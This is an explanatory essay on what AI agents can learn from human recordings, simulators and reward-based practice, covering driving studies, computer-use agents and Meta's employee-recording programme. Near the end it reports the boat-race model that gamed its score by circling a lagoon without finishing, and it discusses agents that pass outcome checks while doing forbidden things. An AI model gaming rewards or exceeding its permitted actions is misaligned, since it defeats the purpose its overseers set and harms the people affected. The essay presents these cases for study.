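In a simulator, a model can try options that nobody in the log took, but the results depend on what the simulator's builders included. If they left out a bridge's weight limit, heavy lorries will cross safely every time, and more training will strengthen the model's prediction that crossing is safe.

A trial on the real bridge can reveal the limit even if nobody wrote it down. However, the firm learns only about results that it measures and that happen during the trial. If one crossing in 10,000 cracks the deck, a trial of 300 crossings has only a 3% chance of cracking it.

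| Source of evidence | What the haulier can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' answers | How to recover from a wrong turn | Constraints that the drivers are wrong about |
| Simulator | Results of untried routes under the simulator's rules | Anything the builders omitted or got wrong |
| Real trips with checked results | Actual queues, tolls and arrival times | Rare or slow damage, and rules that nobody enforced during the trial |

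### Two early driving studies

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, reports that plain cloning was not enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples. The researchers therefore altered recorded trips to put the car in positions a good driver would avoid, and added training penalties for undesirable events and for failing to make progress. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car. Through these changes, the researchers supplied the knowledge that crashes are bad, which logs of careful driving contain only implicitly.

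Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let a model practise in a simulator built from recorded traffic. They had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, and used a separate model to rank the segments by how likely a collision or near miss was. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

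The first part is the reward the policy collects in the simulator. The second is the usual cloning objective, weighted by $\lambda$. Both parts guide the policy in situations the log covers well, while the reward mostly guides it in unfamiliar ones.

On the hardest scenarios, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Imitation did well in easy scenarios, which the log covers better. Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

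The weight $\lambda$ also determines how readily a model departs from what people did. Suppose every driver in the log takes the ring road in some situation, but the bridge is worth $\Delta$ more in the simulator. If we treat this as a single decision, the best policy under the formula takes the ring road on a share $\lambda/\Delta$ of trips when $\Delta > \lambda$, and on every trip otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy takes the bridge on half of the trips if it is worth 2 more, and never if it is worth 0.9 more. A high weight keeps the model from exploiting small errors in the simulator, but it also preserves drivers' habits when there is no good reason for them.

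The reward penalised the car, up to a limit, for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. At each moment, the penalty was 1 for touching another vehicle and 2 for being a metre or more off the road, so a collision scored better than swerving that far onto an empty verge. The policy received the state of the traffic lights as input, but the reward had no term for them, so it had to learn to obey them by imitating people. Some constraints in this study therefore came from the developers' reward and others from the log.

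The simulator had known errors too. Other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the model did, so a car that would have braked to let the model merge kept going. Lu and colleagues limited this problem by using short segments and keeping the policy close to the human driver's behaviour. But a 10-second segment would miss a junction blocked a minute later, and the model was tested in the same kind of simulation it was trained in. The 38% is good evidence that practice reduced these two types of failure, but weaker evidence about safety on real roads.

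### Larger logs and more practice

Imitation has improved with scale since then. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of Waymo models on 500,000 hours of driving. Prediction error fell steadily with more computing power, and the models also got better at driving in simulation, where their own actions affected what came next. This is some evidence that a larger log can help a model act. It is consistent with the kart experiment, in which extra laps only repeated the same situations, because half a million hours of city driving probably contain many unusual ones.

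How a model trains can matter more than its size, though. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) let a traffic simulation model act on its own during training, choosing from its most likely actions the one that kept it closest to the recorded path. The model then learned to return to that path. The 7-million-parameter model outperformed a 102-million-parameter model from the same family. As with DAgger, the model practised in situations its own actions had led to, but a recording replaced the expert. This works only near the recorded path, because the recording doesn't show what to do on a different road.

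Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Copies of the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among each other in a simulator. The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recorded traffic, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It could learn to drive well this way because people had already described the roads, how cars move and the penalties for bad driving. The experiment doesn't show that a model can discover a constraint missing from that description.

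Simulators that learn from data may omit less, but they make other mistakes. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. It can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Waymo can use it to prepare cars for a tornado, but the tornado's effects on traffic are the simulator's predictions, which someone would still have to check against reality.

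### What a screen recording shows

Models that operate computers can learn from recordings of people at work, which show clicks, typing, menus and the screen before and after each action. These recordings contain more than the haulier's log does. An open menu lists many of the options, and a greyed-out button shows that one is unavailable. If someone opens a menu and closes it again, they may have considered an option and rejected it.

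Many constraints are still invisible. Suppose an office worker approves invoices up to £5,000 and forwards larger ones to her manager. The recording shows this pattern, which could reflect a company rule, a software permission or her own caution. If the software hides the approval button for large invoices, a model using her account can't approve them. If the firm runs the model from an administrator's account, the button will be visible, but the recording has no example of someone seeing it on a large invoice and choosing not to click it. The recording is also unlikely to include a phone call in which her manager told her to hold a payment.

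*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on recordings of people doing about 22,600 computer tasks. The recordings didn't include people's reasons, so the researchers had a language model write plausible reasoning for each step, and found that this helped performance keep improving as they added data. The 32-billion-parameter version completed 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that checks the final state of the computer, for example whether the right file exists. The written reasons may be useful for training even when they are wrong about why a person clicked. But because they are the language model's guesses, we can't tell from them what the person was allowed to do.

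### Adding checked outcomes

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared imitation with practice on Android phones. A model trained only on human demonstrations completed 17.7% of the test tasks. It completed 67.2% after further training on its own attempts, with a second model judging whether each had succeeded. The researchers attribute the weakness of imitation partly to websites that change and respond unpredictably, which a fixed recording can't fully capture.

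A simpler way to use outcomes is to have the model attempt tasks and then imitate only its own successful attempts. This method reached 57.8%, about four fifths of the way from imitation alone to the best result. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having records of what works on the current websites, including recoveries from the model's own mistakes.

Recent commercial models do much better on such benchmarks. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. It's unclear from this score how much recordings and practice each contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published a version trained without one or the other.

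The benchmarks also check only some consequences. If a task is to email a spreadsheet to a customer, a program can verify that the email went out with the right attachment. The program would count the task as a success even if the spreadsheet contained another customer's data, unless someone had added a check for that. A model trained on this outcome learns that the action works and gets no signal that it was forbidden.

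### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications and take occasional screenshots, according to The Irish Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted to make its models better at tasks such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts, as part of a plan to build agents that do office work on their own. It said it would use the data only to train models.

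Recordings suit the narrower aim well because they show exactly how people use menus. They are much less suited to teaching an agent which tasks it is allowed to do. The announcement is not evidence that the method achieves either aim.

Employees could not opt out at first, and many objected. By early June, after more than 1,500 had signed a petition, Meta was letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a BBC report cited in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). Later that month, Meta suspended the programme because collected data had become accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) lists private conversations and information about employees' performance among the exposed material. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed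 the data improperly.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also gave a technical reason for the wider opt-outs. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he says the programme was collecting too much of the same thing and that variety matters far more than volume. This fits the kart and Manhattan experiments, where more examples of the same purposeful behaviour added little. But opt-outs reduce volume without necessarily adding variety. If people pause the recording when they handle passwords, immigration papers or card details, the log will cover the tasks where permissions matter most the least.

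Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September, though not cancelled, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no change in the programme's status after 11 September.

Accounts of what happened to the data conflict. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says a Meta manager told staff in July that the company hadn't used the data to train its latest models. The same month, Bosworth reportedly said the data had been more useful than expected. Meta hasn't explained how it used the data or whether any model trained on it, so the programme doesn't yet show what a model can learn from such recordings.

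### Is imitation the right place to start?

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models which learn mainly from human data can't go far beyond what people already know. They want systems to learn mostly from their own actions, with rewards based on measured results. They point out that a person who judges an action before seeing its result can reward only what they already think is good. They imagine a system trained to reason like people several thousand years ago, which might explain physics in terms of spirits. To correct this, it would have to make predictions and see them fail. The haulier's drivers who wrongly believe the bridge is closed are a small example of the same problem.

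In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, compared training on human text to a crude version of evolution, which gets a model to the point where it can start to learn by reinforcement. Lu and colleagues make the related argument that imitation teaches driving habits and conventions that are hard to write into a reward. Without imitation, they argue, a car may be technically safe but drive unnaturally or fail to make progress.

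Learning from rewards can depend heavily on how well the model performs at the start. Suppose an office task takes ten correct clicks and each screen offers 20 places to click. A model that clicks at random will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, so it will practically never receive a reward to learn from. If imitation first makes it right 80% of the time at each step, it will succeed on about 11% of attempts and get plenty of rewards to learn from.

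The experiments mostly fit this explanation. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) trained language models to use websites by rewarding successful attempts, and found that an initial stage of imitation was important even though the models had already learned from human text. In *Video PreTraining* (VPT; Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), a model first trained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos learned by trial and error to make a diamond pickaxe in a small share of games. A model trained from scratch under the same conditions achieved almost nothing.

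But a later system, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It built a model of the game from its own experience and practised inside that model. It also received rewards for intermediate steps such as collecting wood. The self-play study also achieved good driving without recorded human driving. So imitation isn't always necessary, but it seems to matter most when success is rare, there are few rewards along the way and trials are expensive, as a billion kilometres of trial and error with real lorries would be.

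Starting with imitation also has a drawback, which Silver and Sutton's argument helps to explain. The model can learn from an action's consequences only if it takes the action, so a habit copied from the log can preserve a false constraint for a long time. If a cloned policy crosses the bridge on one trip in 10,000, it will need about 10,000 trips on average to make its first crossing. The firm could avoid this delay by deliberately trying the bridge after somebody has confirmed that it is safe and legal.

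AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver and Sutton use as an example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million of its own, while a program checked each step. That check is unusually reliable, whereas in most jobs a reward leaves out something that people care about.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a model trained to score points in a boat race. The model found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, while catching fire, hitting other boats and never finishing the race. It learned from real consequences in the game, but the score didn't include the purpose of racing. A log of human races would have contained strong evidence of that purpose, because people head for the finish.

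Silver and Sutton expect to handle such errors by letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count as reward. This should work for results that users notice. If a model sends overweight lorries over a bridge and they arrive early, the haulier may be pleased until the deck cracks. The old drivers' habit of going round would have been a useful warning, even if nobody knew the reason for it.
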